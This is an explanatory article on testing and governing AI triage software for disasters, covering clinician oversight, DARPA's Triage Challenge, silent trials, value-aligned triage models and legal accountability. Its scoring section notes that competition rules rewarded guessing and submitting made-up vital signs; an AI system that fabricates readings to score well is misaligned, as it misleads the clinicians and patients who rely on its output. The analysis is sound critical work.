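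Clinicians who have the final say may still not catch the software's errors. In the experiment with 259 participants, clinicians made worse decisions when they were shown wrong predictions, even though they were free to reject them. Failure to act on correct predictions is just as well documented. Dispatchers in Copenhagen kept control of every call and missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. In the earlier emergency department study without AI, physicians who reassessed nurses' scores moved about a fifth of the fully documented intensive-care patients out of the red category.

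A rule that a clinician must confirm every score protects patients least when many casualties arrive at once, which is also when the rule is most likely to be invoked. If 120 casualties arrive in an hour, a single clinician has 30 seconds for each, including the time to walk between them. She could comply by pressing "confirm" for every patient without checking the scores. Triage would then be exactly as accurate as the software alone, but slower, and the records would make it look as if a clinician had checked every patient.

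A team can check whether its requirement for human decisions works by counting how often clinicians correct a wrong score and how often they reject a right one. It can then require those decisions where they do more good than harm, for instance before anyone sends a casualty with abdominal pain to the waiting area. Penda used a similar count to find clinicians who were ignoring sound warnings, but changing their behaviour took weeks of coaching. A field team formed the day after an earthquake won't have those weeks, so planners should expect its clinicians to respond to alerts more as Penda's did in the first month than after coaching.

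## How can a system be tested before and during a disaster?

Researchers can't create a real disaster to test triage software, so they have to assess its safety through several kinds of test, each of which leaves something out. Developers usually start with tests that put no patients at risk and involve real patients only if the early results are good enough. One of the later stages is a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the scores.

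| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How a fault could harm a patient | How often it will happen |
| Past records | How well the score fits earlier patients | How clinicians respond to it |
| Simulation | The effect of a chosen fault or shortage | Whether the designer's assumptions are true |
| Field exercise | Whether people can use the equipment in noise, rain or darkness | Accuracy on real injuries |
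| Silent trial | Accuracy and data quality on real patients | Whether the score improves decisions |
| Supervised use | How clinicians' decisions change | The rate of rare harms |
| Monitoring | Faults that appear during the incident | Errors in patients whom nobody re-examines |

A single fault can illustrate every stage. Suppose a man has a pulse of 130 and a systolic pressure of 85. His shock index is 1.5, which sets off the 1.4 alarm described earlier. Then the blood pressure cuff slips, and the software displays a normal value of 120 instead of a blank. The calculated index falls to 1.1 and the alarm stops. A medic who sees a full row of numbers has no reason to check the cuff.

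### Looking for the fault before involving patients

In a hazard analysis, developers and clinicians list the ways a system could fail, what each failure would do to a patient and how anyone would notice. The false reading of 120 could come from code that fills gaps with an average, a monitor that repeats its last good reading, or a database that stores blanks as "normal". Possible safeguards include showing a dash in place of a missing reading, displaying the time of the last real one, and blocking any score that depends on missing data. The analysis needs few resources, but it covers only the faults that somebody thinks of.

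Developers can use past records to measure how much damage the fault would do. They can take patients whose outcomes they know, replace some blood pressures with 120, and count how many critical patients drop below the line for urgent care. They should replace readings more often for patients in shock, because cuffs are more likely to fail on them. Deleting the readings, as in the children's hospital test described earlier, tests a different fault, because software can respond to a missing reading but not to a plausible false one.

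Test data can sometimes contain the same fault that a test should detect. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that question patients before they reach an emergency department. One asked mostly yes-or-no questions, and the simulated patient answered "no" about any symptom that the medical record didn't mention. In repeated runs of 40 cases, 78% of the answers were "no". The researchers couldn't tell how many of those symptoms the real patients had denied and how many nobody had written down. A developer who tests on such data can't find out whether treating blanks as "no" is dangerous, because the blanks have already been replaced with "no".

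Simulation can combine the fault with a shortage of treatment places. In the earlier example with 100 casualties and 25 places, ranking by score got an average of 16.6 of the 20 critical patients treated. If the cuff fails on six of the 20 and the false normal values send them to the bottom of the list, at most 14 critical patients can get a place, however good the score is for everyone else. If the screen left those six readings blank instead, a medic could take them by hand. The simulation's weakness is that the programmer chose the number of failures, and the true number could be one or twelve.

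Developers can also have clinicians use the real screen, trigger the fault at a random moment and time how long the clinicians take to notice it. Developers can learn more about the display from this test than from any accuracy figure, and the test doesn't require patients.

### Three years of the DARPA Triage Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran field exercises for triage machines from 2024 to 2026. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the main aim was to find new "signatures" of injury, or patterns in sensor data that could help medics set priorities. DARPA also wanted robust, affordable systems for many kinds of incident, and a community of researchers to develop them. Under its long-term plan, drones and ground robots would search a scene in the first minutes and direct medics to the most urgent casualties. Later, sensors attached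 to casualties would predict who needed a life-saving intervention.

DARPA's Systems Competition tested the first part of this plan with actors and mannequins as casualties. Robots had to keep their distance from the casualties, and team members could not correct the software's triage reports. DARPA also banned internet and cloud connections during runs because such connections often fail after disasters. A separate competition used trauma data to test the second part of the plan, and a virtual one ended after the first year.

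| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Perry, Georgia | Georgia | College Station, Texas |
| Scenarios | Open battlefield, convoy ambush, aeroplane crash | Daytime air crash, night-time convoy attack | Military compound, tornado damage, attack on critical infrastructure |
| Leading teams | DART, Coordinated Robotics | DART, RoboScout | RoboScout, ahead of DART |

DART is a team from the research organisation Battelle, and RoboScout is from the University of Maryland. Both received DARPA funding, so the prize money in the first two years went to self-funded teams. Coordinated Robotics won $120,000 and UAS-DTU won $60,000 in 2024 (DARPA, 2024), and they won $300,000 and $150,000 respectively in 2025.

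The exercises exposed problems that a test on stored data would miss. eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* reports overheating hardware and limited bandwidth in the first round, then smoke, darkness and rough ground in the second. Results also varied widely between runs. In DARPA's published 2025 scores, DART got 536 points in one run, far ahead of every other team, and 192 in the other, where three teams beat it. If DARPA had held only the run where DART scored 192, Coordinated Robotics would have won.

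### How the scoring rewarded guesses

Team Chiron reported that a wrong answer and a blank both scored zero under the first-round rules, and DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2024) confirm this. The only limit on guessing was a cap on the number of reports for each type of finding, set at five more than the number of casualties. A team could therefore guess every sign on every casualty without losing points.

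DARPA later added penalties. If a right answer earns g points, a wrong one loses l and a blank scores nothing, a team should answer when its chance of being right is above

l / (g + l)

| Item | Right | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding, 2024 | +2 | 0 | 0% |
| Severe bleeding, 2025 | +4 | −2 | 33% |
| Each alertness sign, 2025 | +2 | −2 | 50% |
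| Heart rate, 2025 | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| Rapid triage category, 2026 | +1 | −0.5 | 33% |
| Heart rate, 2026 | +1 | 0 | 0% |

The penalties for 2025 come from DARPA's rules for that round. The rules also stopped a casualty's total from falling below zero, so a wrong answer lost a team even less when it had few points for that casualty. Teams could earn extra points for reporting bleeding correctly and quickly.

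The penalty for a wrong answer about bleeding was too small to ever make leaving a blank the better choice. Answering was better whenever the chance of being right was above 33%, and because the only answers were "present" and "absent", the more likely one always had at least a 50% chance. To make teams leave a blank whenever they were less than 80% sure, DARPA would have needed to deduct 16 points for a wrong answer.

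Alertness signs had three or four possible answers, so even the best guess could have less than a 50% chance of being right. For these signs, the penalty would have changed the best strategy. In 2024, Team Chiron's network added 20 right and 28 wrong alertness findings. Under the 2025 rules, these would have lowered the team's score by 16 points if no casualty's total reached the minimum of zero.

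The scoring also treated a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad. A robot that estimated a 40% chance of severe bleeding would therefore score best by reporting "absent", but a medic who considered a missed bleed ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio used earlier, would treat the same casualty as urgent. A team that tuned its software to win would have to retune it before using it on patients.

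No round penalised a false heart rate more than a blank, so a robot that had lost a casualty's pulse could submit 75, which would count as correct if the true rate was between 70 and 80. In the 2026 runs with medics, a team earned points for a casualty's evacuation priority only if it had also submitted a heart or breathing rate, but the accuracy of that rate did not affect the score. These rules gave teams a reason to make up readings, a fault that a safety test should catch. The published rules and results don't show whether any team did so.

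### RoboScout's win and DARPA's claim

The final began with four tests, which DARPA called gates: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing injuries in more detail and measuring vital signs from a distance. The sorting test lasted five minutes and rewarded speed. A correct category earned 80% of the available credit after one minute and 40% after three. Teams could not revise an answer, and they lost half as much credit for a wrong one as they would have earned for a right one.

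Suppose a robot is 70% sure of its assessment after one minute and would be 95% sure after three. A correct report scores 1 and a wrong one scores −0.5, and the score is multiplied by 0.8 after one minute or 0.4 after three. Reporting early has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.44, compared with 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.37 for waiting, so the robot should report early. That makes sense for a first sweep if a medic can correct the mistakes, but less sense if a casualty wrongly marked non-urgent waits for an hour.

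The top four teams then worked with human medics, who used a phone or tablet showing each casualty's location and urgency. The robots entered first and the medics followed ten minutes later. The score for these runs was

100 × (0.20 × L/N + 0.25 × S₁ + 0.25 × S₂ + 0.15 × S₃ + 0.15 × B)

L is the number of urgent casualties a medic reached in time, and N is the number who were expected to die before the end of the run. S₁ and S₂ measure how quickly and accurately the machines found and sorted casualties. S₃ measures the accuracy of evacuation priorities, and B is the share of seats on the first evacuation vehicles that the team gave to people with the highest priority. There were only four to 12 seats, so B accounts for scarcity.

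Only 20 of these 100 points depended directly on saving lives. A team also got a 15-point bonus if its machines worked without remote control for at least 60% of the run, the same number of points it got for reaching three-quarters of the casualties who would otherwise have died. These details come from the 1 August edition of DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), and a later edition followed on 24 August.

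RoboScout won the $1.5 million top prize on 13 November 2026, according to Herschbach (2026), writing for the University of Maryland. It also won $12,500 for measuring vital signs. Its drones and robot dogs carried colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. Software combined past and live observations to estimate each casualty's condition, including aspects the sensors could not observe directly. The medics saw colour-coded pins on a map.

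Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal with a 13-vehicle pile-up and about two dozen casualties. Two medics studied the map before entering and divided the first casualties between them. They were still treating people when the run ended ten minutes later. One of them, James Martin, called the remote assessment "game-changing". He could also see that one yellow casualty had no pictures yet, which is useful information for a display to show. The rules for the final required the medics' display to show location, urgency, severe bleeding and respiratory distress, but did not require it to show missing readings or how old a reading was.

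DARPA's competition was not designed to prove that medics do better with robots than without them. The rules describe no runs by medics alone, so the scores can only compare one machine-assisted team with another. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the competition had "decisively proven that human machine teams outperform every other approachable problem". The wording is unclear, but if he meant that medics do better with robots, the competition's design does not support the claim. Herschbach gives no scores. Martin's praise, like the praise from medics that Battelle reported after the 2025 event, is evidence that users found the system useful, but it doesn't measure how many more casualties the medics reached in time.

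A fair test would send similar medics through matched courses, half after robots had searched the course and half without robots. It would also need to account for the robots' ten-minute head start. In the final, casualties began to deteriorate only when the medics could enter, so none got worse during the robots' search. This is reasonable if an ambulance is still on its way, but not if medics are already at the scene and have to wait for a drone.

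A test's results also depend on its definitions. DARPA defined severe bleeding by visible blood. The woman beside the derailed train was bleeding inside her abdomen, so she would have counted as "non-urgent" if she had no breathing problem, and a robot that sent medics elsewhere would have been correct under the rules.

### The US Army's exercise in Poland

In May 2026, the US Army tested sensors that medics attach to casualties. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* reports that the Army received 198 submissions for a challenge with a $999,000 prize fund and invited six companies to Bemowo Piskie, Poland. The companies trained soldiers to use their devices. Combat medics then applied the sensors at the point of injury, and evaluators followed the casualties through successive treatment points.

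The U.S. Army article *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge* describes some of the questions planners wanted to answer, such as whether the devices gave useful information, whether they got in the way of treatment and whether soldiers would trust them. A field exercise is a good way to answer these questions because weather, gloves and bad connections can make a device useless even if its algorithm is excellent.

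Hepburn also says evaluators could assess whether the devices identified internal bleeding. This is harder to accept because the casualties were simulated, so the organisers would have had to supply any signs of internal bleeding, as in other exercises. Neither account explains how they did this. Hepburn reports that the Army collected performance data and would use them to choose a product, but neither account gives a detection rate, a triage time or a comparison with medics who had no sensors.

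An exercise like this could test what happens when a reading is lost. An organiser could loosen a casualty's cuff while the medic was busy with someone else, then record what the screen displayed, how long the medic took to notice and whether the casualty's priority changed.

### Why 20 casualties prove little

Suppose a system goes through an exercise with 20 critical casualties and misses none of them. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and for n casualties without a miss it is

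1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Critical casualties, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A system that misses one critical patient in eight could still get a perfect result with 20 casualties. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% requires about 300 critical casualties without a miss, or about 470 if there is one miss. DARPA expected 10 to 12 casualties in each run of the first round. If four of them were critical, a team would need about 75 runs without a miss.

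Simulated casualties may not be independent tests. Twenty mannequins with the same painted wound, in the same light and in front of the same camera, provide less information than 20 different patients. An exercise could also miss a rare fault. If the cuff slips on one casualty in 50, an exercise with 20 casualties has a 33% chance of including that fault at least once. Organisers should trigger rare faults on purpose to see what happens after them, although this doesn't show how often they occur.

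### From a silent trial to supervised use

A silent trial can include enough patients, which an exercise can't. In the validation of the Army's bleeding app, 9% of patients were bleeding. At that rate, a hospital would need about 3,250 trauma patients to include 299 who were bleeding. Seeing that many would take a long time in one department but is feasible across several.

Lost readings are easier to study because any patient can provide data, not only critical ones. Staff disconnect blood pressure cuffs throughout the day to move or wash patients. Researchers can compare the software's record of what it would have displayed with the monitor's raw signal, and count how often it would have shown a pressure unsupported by a measurement. They should agree beforehand when to interrupt the silent trial and alert staff, for example if the record suggests that a patient is bleeding and nobody has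 noticed.

A silent trial does not show how clinicians would use the score. Once a system has any legal approval it needs, the next step is to let a few clinicians see its scores under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report from these early studies, which come between tests on stored data and large trials.

Several of its items fit triage well. Researchers should describe the intended users and how the system fits into their work. They should explain how the software handled missing or poor-quality data, which would reveal the false 120. They should also report malfunctions and risks to patients, how often users departed from the advice and why, how easy the system was to use, and any changes made to it during the study. If a developer fixes the display halfway through, the results before and after the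 fix come from two different systems.

A triage nurse could record her own category before seeing the score, and a second clinician with no other duties could check the patient's blood pressure by hand whenever a reading disappeared. That would show whether nurses notice a dash on the screen and measure again. DECIDE-AI doesn't set a pass mark, so a study can meet all its reporting requirements and still describe an unsafe system. Early studies are also usually small, so the table above applies to them as well.

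### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

No earlier test can fully reproduce the next disaster, so a team needs to keep checking the system while using it. Data on deaths and operations come too late to guide the first hours, but the team can immediately track the share of missing readings, the number of deferred cases and how often clinicians override the score. The software can also check its own data for false values. Real blood pressure varies a little, so ten identical readings in a row suggest that a stored number has replaced the actual measurement.

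Someone also has to re-examine casualties the system rated as low-risk, or the team will never learn about most of the system's misses. In the simulated shortage, 75 people were waiting without a treatment place, including the six with falsely normal blood pressure readings. A medic who re-measured ten of the 75 at random would have a 59% chance of finding at least one of the six. At a minute each, that would take ten minutes, which is a long time in a disaster but probably worth it early on, when finding one false value could protect everyone who arrives afterwards.

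The team should decide before the disaster what will make it stop. One confirmed case of a lost reading shown as normal should be enough to stop using every score that depends on that sensor, because the same software is running on all the other devices. Ordinary misses need a different rule, since even a good system has some. Here are two possible rules for the first 20 critical casualties whose true condition the team confirms:

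| Rule | Chance of stopping a system that misses 5% | Chance of stopping a system that misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the second miss | 26% | 93% |
| Stop at the third miss | 8% | 79% |

The stricter rule stops more bad systems, but it also stops about a quarter of those that meet the 5% target. Which rule is better depends on what the team would use instead. Stopping a system that misses 5% of critical casualties does real harm if the alternative is a paper protocol that misses 20%, but little harm if an experienced surgeon is free to take over triage.

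After switching off the score, the team would still have to correct the decisions already made with it. They would have to find everyone the system scored after the last reading known to be good and assess them again with a card such as START. They can do this only if the software has kept the raw readings with their times and somebody can still open that record when the network is down.

### What a test report should state

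One accuracy figure can't measure all this. Heerschap and colleagues propose a broader framework, SAFE-Triage, which combines human ratings, automatic measures, ratings by a language model and simulated cases. Clinicians rate 13 qualities from 1 to 6, including prudence, whether the tool asked enough questions and whether its recommendation was appropriate.

The researchers' own comparison of two tools shows why the extra measures are useful. One tool was a language model given instructions, and the other used a statistical model to set the ESI level. The statistical tool gave the same level every time in 20 repeated runs, but it matched the nurse's level in only 42.8% of 10,030 past cases, against 57.5% for the language model. An automatic formula rated the statistical tool's text easier to read, but clinicians rated the language model's text clearer.

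Clinicians gave the language model 5.35 out of 6 for the appropriateness of its recommendations in 40 cases. In the larger test, it under-triaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of those at level 1, the most urgent. The nurses in that test had vital signs that the model lacked, so the comparison is partly unfair. Still, a good average rating on 40 cases is weak evidence that the model is safe for the sickest patients. Two emergency physicians who reviewed the cases later gave lower marks, mainly for prudence and user trust. The raters also knew which tool they were judging. The language model's ratings agreed only weakly with theirs, so it can't replace them as raters.

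SAFE-Triage was designed for tools that advise patients, and the comparison did not test a shortage of beds or broken equipment. A report on a disaster system should also state:

- coverage, meaning the share of casualties and of individual signs for which the system gave an answer, with measured values kept apart from inferred ones;
- under-triage and over-triage among answered cases, and separately among those it withheld, because a system can look accurate by passing all the difficult patients to someone else;
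- the time from reaching a casualty to a final decision, including attaching sensors and waiting for any review;
- the workload for everyone involved, not just the medics (in DARPA's final, each team could have six people operating up to ten machines);
- how many critical patients would get treatment at several levels of shortage, such as ten, 25 and 40 places for 100 casualties;
- results after a sensor, battery or network fails, with failed runs included in the totals and a count of how often the screen showed a number that nobody had measured.

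## Who sets the priorities, and who answers for the decision?

A model can estimate each casualty's chance of surviving, but those estimates don't determine who should get the last treatment place. A triage system also has value judgements built into it, including the cost ratio and the choice of goal. People have to be responsible for making these choices and for answering to the patients who lose out.

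### Two casualties and one operating table

Suppose one operating table is free and two people need it. A man of 70 has a 40% chance of surviving without surgery and a 90% chance with it. A woman of 30 has a 10% chance without surgery and a 50% chance with it. If they survive, he can expect to live about 12 more years and she about 50.

| Principle | Man, 70 | Woman, 30 | Who gets the table |
|---|---|---|---|
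| Most lives saved (gain in chance of survival) | 50 points | 40 points | The man |
| Most life-years (gain × years left) | 6 years | 20 years | The woman |
| Greatest need (chance of survival without surgery) | 40% | 10% | The woman |
| Equal chances | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | Whoever wins a coin toss |

If their ages were swapped, saving the most life-years would favour the man, and only greatest need would favour the woman.

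The rule of saving the most lives counts everyone's survival equally, whatever their age. In ten emergencies like this one, operating on the man each time would leave about ten survivors, and operating on the woman would leave nine. People who didn't know which casualty they would be would have good reason to choose this rule, because it gives them the best average chance of living.

The argument for counting life-years is that treatment only postpones death, so the length of the delay should matter. A rule that counts only lives saved treats an extra week and an extra 50 years as equal. But counting years disadvantages older people, disabled people, and anyone whose life expectancy is short because of poverty.

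Under the principle of greatest need, the person who would be worst off without help comes first. Here that is the woman, who will almost certainly die without surgery, while the man has a fair chance. This is close to the humanitarian principle of impartiality, which *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes as giving priority to the most urgent cases irrespective of race, nationality, gender or religion. Taken to its limit, though, the principle of greatest need would give the operating table to someone whom surgery could hardly help.

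A coin toss treats neither life as worth less than the other, and it leaves no room for bribery or prejudice. If the estimates are right, it would lose half a life on average over the ten emergencies. But the two gains differ by only ten points, which could easily be less than the error in the estimates. The case for equal chances is therefore strongest when the score can't reliably separate the people.

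Developers choose among these principles when they decide what a model should predict. A model that predicts who would die without treatment ranks patients by need and puts the woman first, whereas Jin and colleagues' fluid algorithm is designed to maximize recoveries. An opinion piece in The National argues that even "life-saving" has incompatible meanings, and that software can make a choice between them look objective. This criticism is fair when a score has no stated aim, but less so when its developers publish the aim and let others challenge it.

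### Matching a medic's values in the In the Moment programme

DARPA's In the Moment programme takes its priorities from people instead of a single principle. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the goal as battlefield triage algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans. The programme also aims to produce a numerical alignment score for how closely a person and an algorithm match, and to test whether a higher score makes the person more willing to delegate to the algorithm.

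*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early dataset of 62 triage scenarios labelled with six attributes, including fairness, willingness to take risks and "moral desert", the idea that people who behaved better deserve priority. The researchers steered language models by describing the desired attributes in the prompt. *ALIGN* (2025) shows the effect in a case with an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop him. The thief's injuries were worse, and the unadjusted model put him first for treatment. With moral desert set high, the model put the other person first.

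Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a more precise method:

1. The developers write a target profile, with a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute.
2. A language model scores every available option on every attribute, using similar past cases as examples.
3. A formula picks the option with the smallest distance from the target, √Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)², where sᵢ is the option's score on attribute i and tᵢ is the target.

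Suppose "treat the thief" scores 0.1 on merit and "treat the other person" scores 0.9. The system chooses the option whose score is closer to the medic's target. If the target is 0.8, it treats the other person first. If the target is 0.3, it treats the thief first, even though nobody's injuries have changed. In this general form of the method, the severity of the injuries counts only if the developers include it as an attribute.

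Adams and colleagues tested the method on general moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers. Kitware (2025), which developed the method, has applied it to military triage. People can inspect the method's scores and target, which is an advantage over an ordinary language model, whose values are hard to find.

The latest results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues presented at the 2026 MHSRS, a US military health research symposium. They studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and measured how much each person prioritized less blameworthy patients, members of their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with current ones. Each participant then saw decisions by an AI that matched their profile, one that didn't, and one that hadn't been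 adjusted.

When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that this met the programme's target, which had risen from 60% in the first phase. But a forced choice between two AIs doesn't show that medics would rather delegate to either than decide for themselves. The correlation between alignment and trust ratings was also weak, at about 0.2, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

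In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials at two military bases. The attributes included the patient's likely quality and length of life, so the trials directly raised the life-years question. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only after the exercise that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared values, but the trials therefore measured willingness to delegate to someone who appeared to be a colleague. Dstl has not published results.

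*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegation should depend on the delegate's accuracy and available actions as well as on shared values. A medic would do better to rely on a system that detects internal bleeding but weighs merit slightly differently from her than on one that shares her values exactly but misses the bleeding.

### Whose values the system should match

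The best argument for In the Moment is that experienced medics already disagree about hard cases, so any system will favour some medics' values, and those values are better written down. AI support may also benefit the medics. Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, present it as a way to reduce moral injury, the lasting distress people can suffer after acting against their own values. The opinion piece in The National takes the opposite view, that people who ration care ought to feel the moral burden of doing so. The two positions are compatible if the system does some of the repetitive sorting and a person still decides whether to leave someone untreated.

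A bigger objection is that a system can match an expert's values without matching the affected community's. A medic may want to treat her own unit first, and a system that copies her will put that unit ahead of villagers hurt in the same explosion. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows "only urgent medical reasons" to set the order of treatment for wounded members of armed forces, including the enemy's. Treating the thief later because he is a thief, even though his injuries are worse, goes against that standard. Dstl's example about affiliation is less troubling because the patients' injuries are comparable, but it still isn't obvious that a shared affiliation should decide who is treated first.

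DARPA assigned one part of the programme to provide legal, moral and ethical expertise, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. Although expert advice can rule out some bad targets, it can't show that patients would accept the rest.

Asking the community is difficult because the way a decision is presented can affect whether someone accepts the same outcome. In *From Recommendation to Reflection*, Samkari and Eskridge study how stable people's moral values are when the presentation changes. The result can also depend on how the answers are combined. Suppose three of five residents rank saving the most lives first, need second and a lottery third, while the other two rank need first, the lottery second and saving the most lives third. Most residents prefer saving the most lives to prioritising need, but need wins by seven points to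 six under a Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second.

This matters for AI because, as Nowak (2026) points out in *AllotNet*, standard methods of learning from people's choices can amount to a Borda count when people differ in ways the model's data don't capture. The resulting rule may match no group's priorities. AllotNet, a model for allocating humanitarian aid, is designed to learn eight sets of priorities and weight them by each participant's background. This keeps the disagreement visible, but a person still has to choose the weights for the final ranking. Nowak has trained the model only on a synthetic population, so its results are not yet evidence of what any real community wants.

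### A queue that may not reject anyone

In AllotNet, the software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak's reasons are that a person can be asked "why?" and that technology should change slowly where a mistake can deprive someone of aid. The rule works reasonably well for a food programme in which a reviewer can reach everyone on the list before they go hungry.

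It works much less well when a low place in the queue means no care. Suppose software ranks 100 casualties and one clinician reviews them in order, taking a minute for each. The 80th person waits 79 minutes. If he is bleeding and has an hour to live, his ranking has in effect denied him care, although he will be recorded as still waiting for review. If there are only 25 treatment places, a clinician who works down the list until they are full may never reach him.

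The problem is most serious for the expectant category. A hospital can forbid software from assigning it but still let the software rank patients by expected benefit, which puts the same people at the bottom. This may be worse for them than being labelled expectant. A clinician who assigns that label has at least looked at the patient, and can arrange pain relief and plan a reassessment if more supplies arrive. Nobody has to do any of this for a patient who is only ranked low.

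The rule could still protect patients if "reject" included any ranking that would probably leave a person untreated until it was too late. The software would send those cases straight to the clinician who has authority over the expectant category. It can identify patients with a high risk of death and little predicted benefit from treatment, but not those whose risk it has underestimated, so the team would still need to re-check random patients near the bottom of the list.

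The person at the bottom of the queue also needs to know why he is there. Nowak makes the model's weights readable for this purpose, but has withheld the names of its seven criteria until August 2030 so that they don't influence future study participants. That is defensible for research, but if an agency used the model before then, the people in the queue would have no way to challenge the criteria.

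### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that prioritises emergency calls. Developers must manage risks, keep technical records, build in logging and make effective human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Evidence on how clinicians respond to alerts shows that a legal duty of oversight doesn't make the overseer effective.

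The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption would cover In the Moment, but not a civilian hospital in the EU using the same software. Nowak discusses a separate entry on public assistance, which covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. The triage entry has no such limit, so it can also apply to a charity's clinic. The Act would usually not apply to a field hospital in Bangladesh or Sudan.

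In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support for health professionals, but only if the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A medic with half a minute for each casualty has little time for that review, so the FDA's guidance generally keeps software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, even after a January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to some other decision support. APPRAISE-HRI, the Army's app for assessing bleeding, also analyses signals from a monitor, and it went through FDA clearance despite being for military use.

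Some of the organisations most likely to run a disaster hospital may be beyond the reach of national courts. A 1946 convention gives the United Nations immunity from legal process unless it agrees to waive it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has similar protection in many countries through agreements with their governments. This immunity is meant to stop a government, which may itself be a party to the conflict, from using its courts to control aid or seize confidential records. Ordinary charities don't usually have it.

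When an organisation has legal immunity, the people it harms may have no way to get compensation. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, thousands of people died. The UN declined to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and a US appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The convention that grants this immunity also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private disputes, but the Haitian claimants never got a hearing. Patients harmed by a UN agency's triage software could face the same obstacle.

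### What humanitarian organisations ask for and report

Voluntary standards matter more where courts have little power. SAFE AI, which the CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory published with UK government funding, asks aid organisations to:

- make someone inside the organisation accountable for AI risks, instead of leaving them to the supplier;
- assess a system before making major design or purchasing decisions, and again when the system or setting changes;
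- secure a contractual right to audit it, including after the contract ends;
- tell people when AI shapes decisions about them, and give them a way to understand and contest those decisions.

These would be useful terms for a triage system, especially the right to audit, because a family may not ask questions until long after the field hospital has closed. The last item is harder to apply, since an unconscious casualty can't contest a decision. A relative or patient advocate would have to do so, and the team would need to explain the system's priorities to the community beforehand.

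McElhinney and colleagues state that SAFE AI creates no binding obligations and doesn't certify anyone. They hope to introduce independent audits in a second phase, which still needs investment. Until then, an organisation can claim to follow the framework without anyone checking how its software affects people.

Staff seem to be adopting AI faster than their employers are setting rules for it. According to The National, 90% of field workers use AI tools, while fewer than a quarter of their employers have formal policies. The article doesn't name the source of these figures, so they are only a rough indication. A medic who pastes a casualty's details into a chatbot on her own phone would be using an untested triage system, and the agency might have no record of the advice.

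Published accounts of field deployments mostly concern information about whole areas. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* describes a tool, made by Data Friendly Space, that summarises crisis reports. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the tool treated government propaganda as reliable news, and a local information unit noticed the error during a manual review. In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, it treated Gaza and the West Bank as one area, which obscured how severe conditions in Gaza were. Staff changed the system to report on smaller areas. These corrections show that human review can work when reviewers know the place and have time to read, but a medic with forty casualties does not have that time.

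*What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) reports that forecasting tools sometimes rated places with little data as less at risk than they were, so analysts began to flag those places for closer review. This lesson applies more directly to patients, since a casualty with missing readings also needs closer review. Both accounts come from people who work for organisations that build such tools, and neither measures how often staff failed to notice an error.

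### One wrong decision

Suppose the man whose blood pressure cuff slipped is in an aid agency's field hospital. The software shows a normal 120 instead of his true 85 and ranks him near the bottom. A clinician confirms the ranking after a glance at the screen, and the man dies two hours later.

| | Can explain | Can correct | Can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the software filled the gap with 120 | The fault, for later patients | Perhaps, under product liability law or its contract |
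| Agency | Why it chose the system and how it trained staff | Its use of the system, and the priority of others already scored | Yes, but immunity may prevent a claim |
| Clinician | What she saw and did | His priority, if she notices in time | Usually only through her employer or insurer |
| Patient or family | How his condition changed | Nothing directly, but they can ask for another check | No |

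Mahanta and Johnson argue that when humans make the final decision, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement. In this case, that view could put all the blame on the clinician. Only she could have saved him at the time, but the screen did not show that the reading was false, and she may have had 30 seconds to decide. The developer chose how the software would handle a lost reading, and the agency decided how many patients she would have to review. Both should answer for those choices, even though she pressed "confirm".

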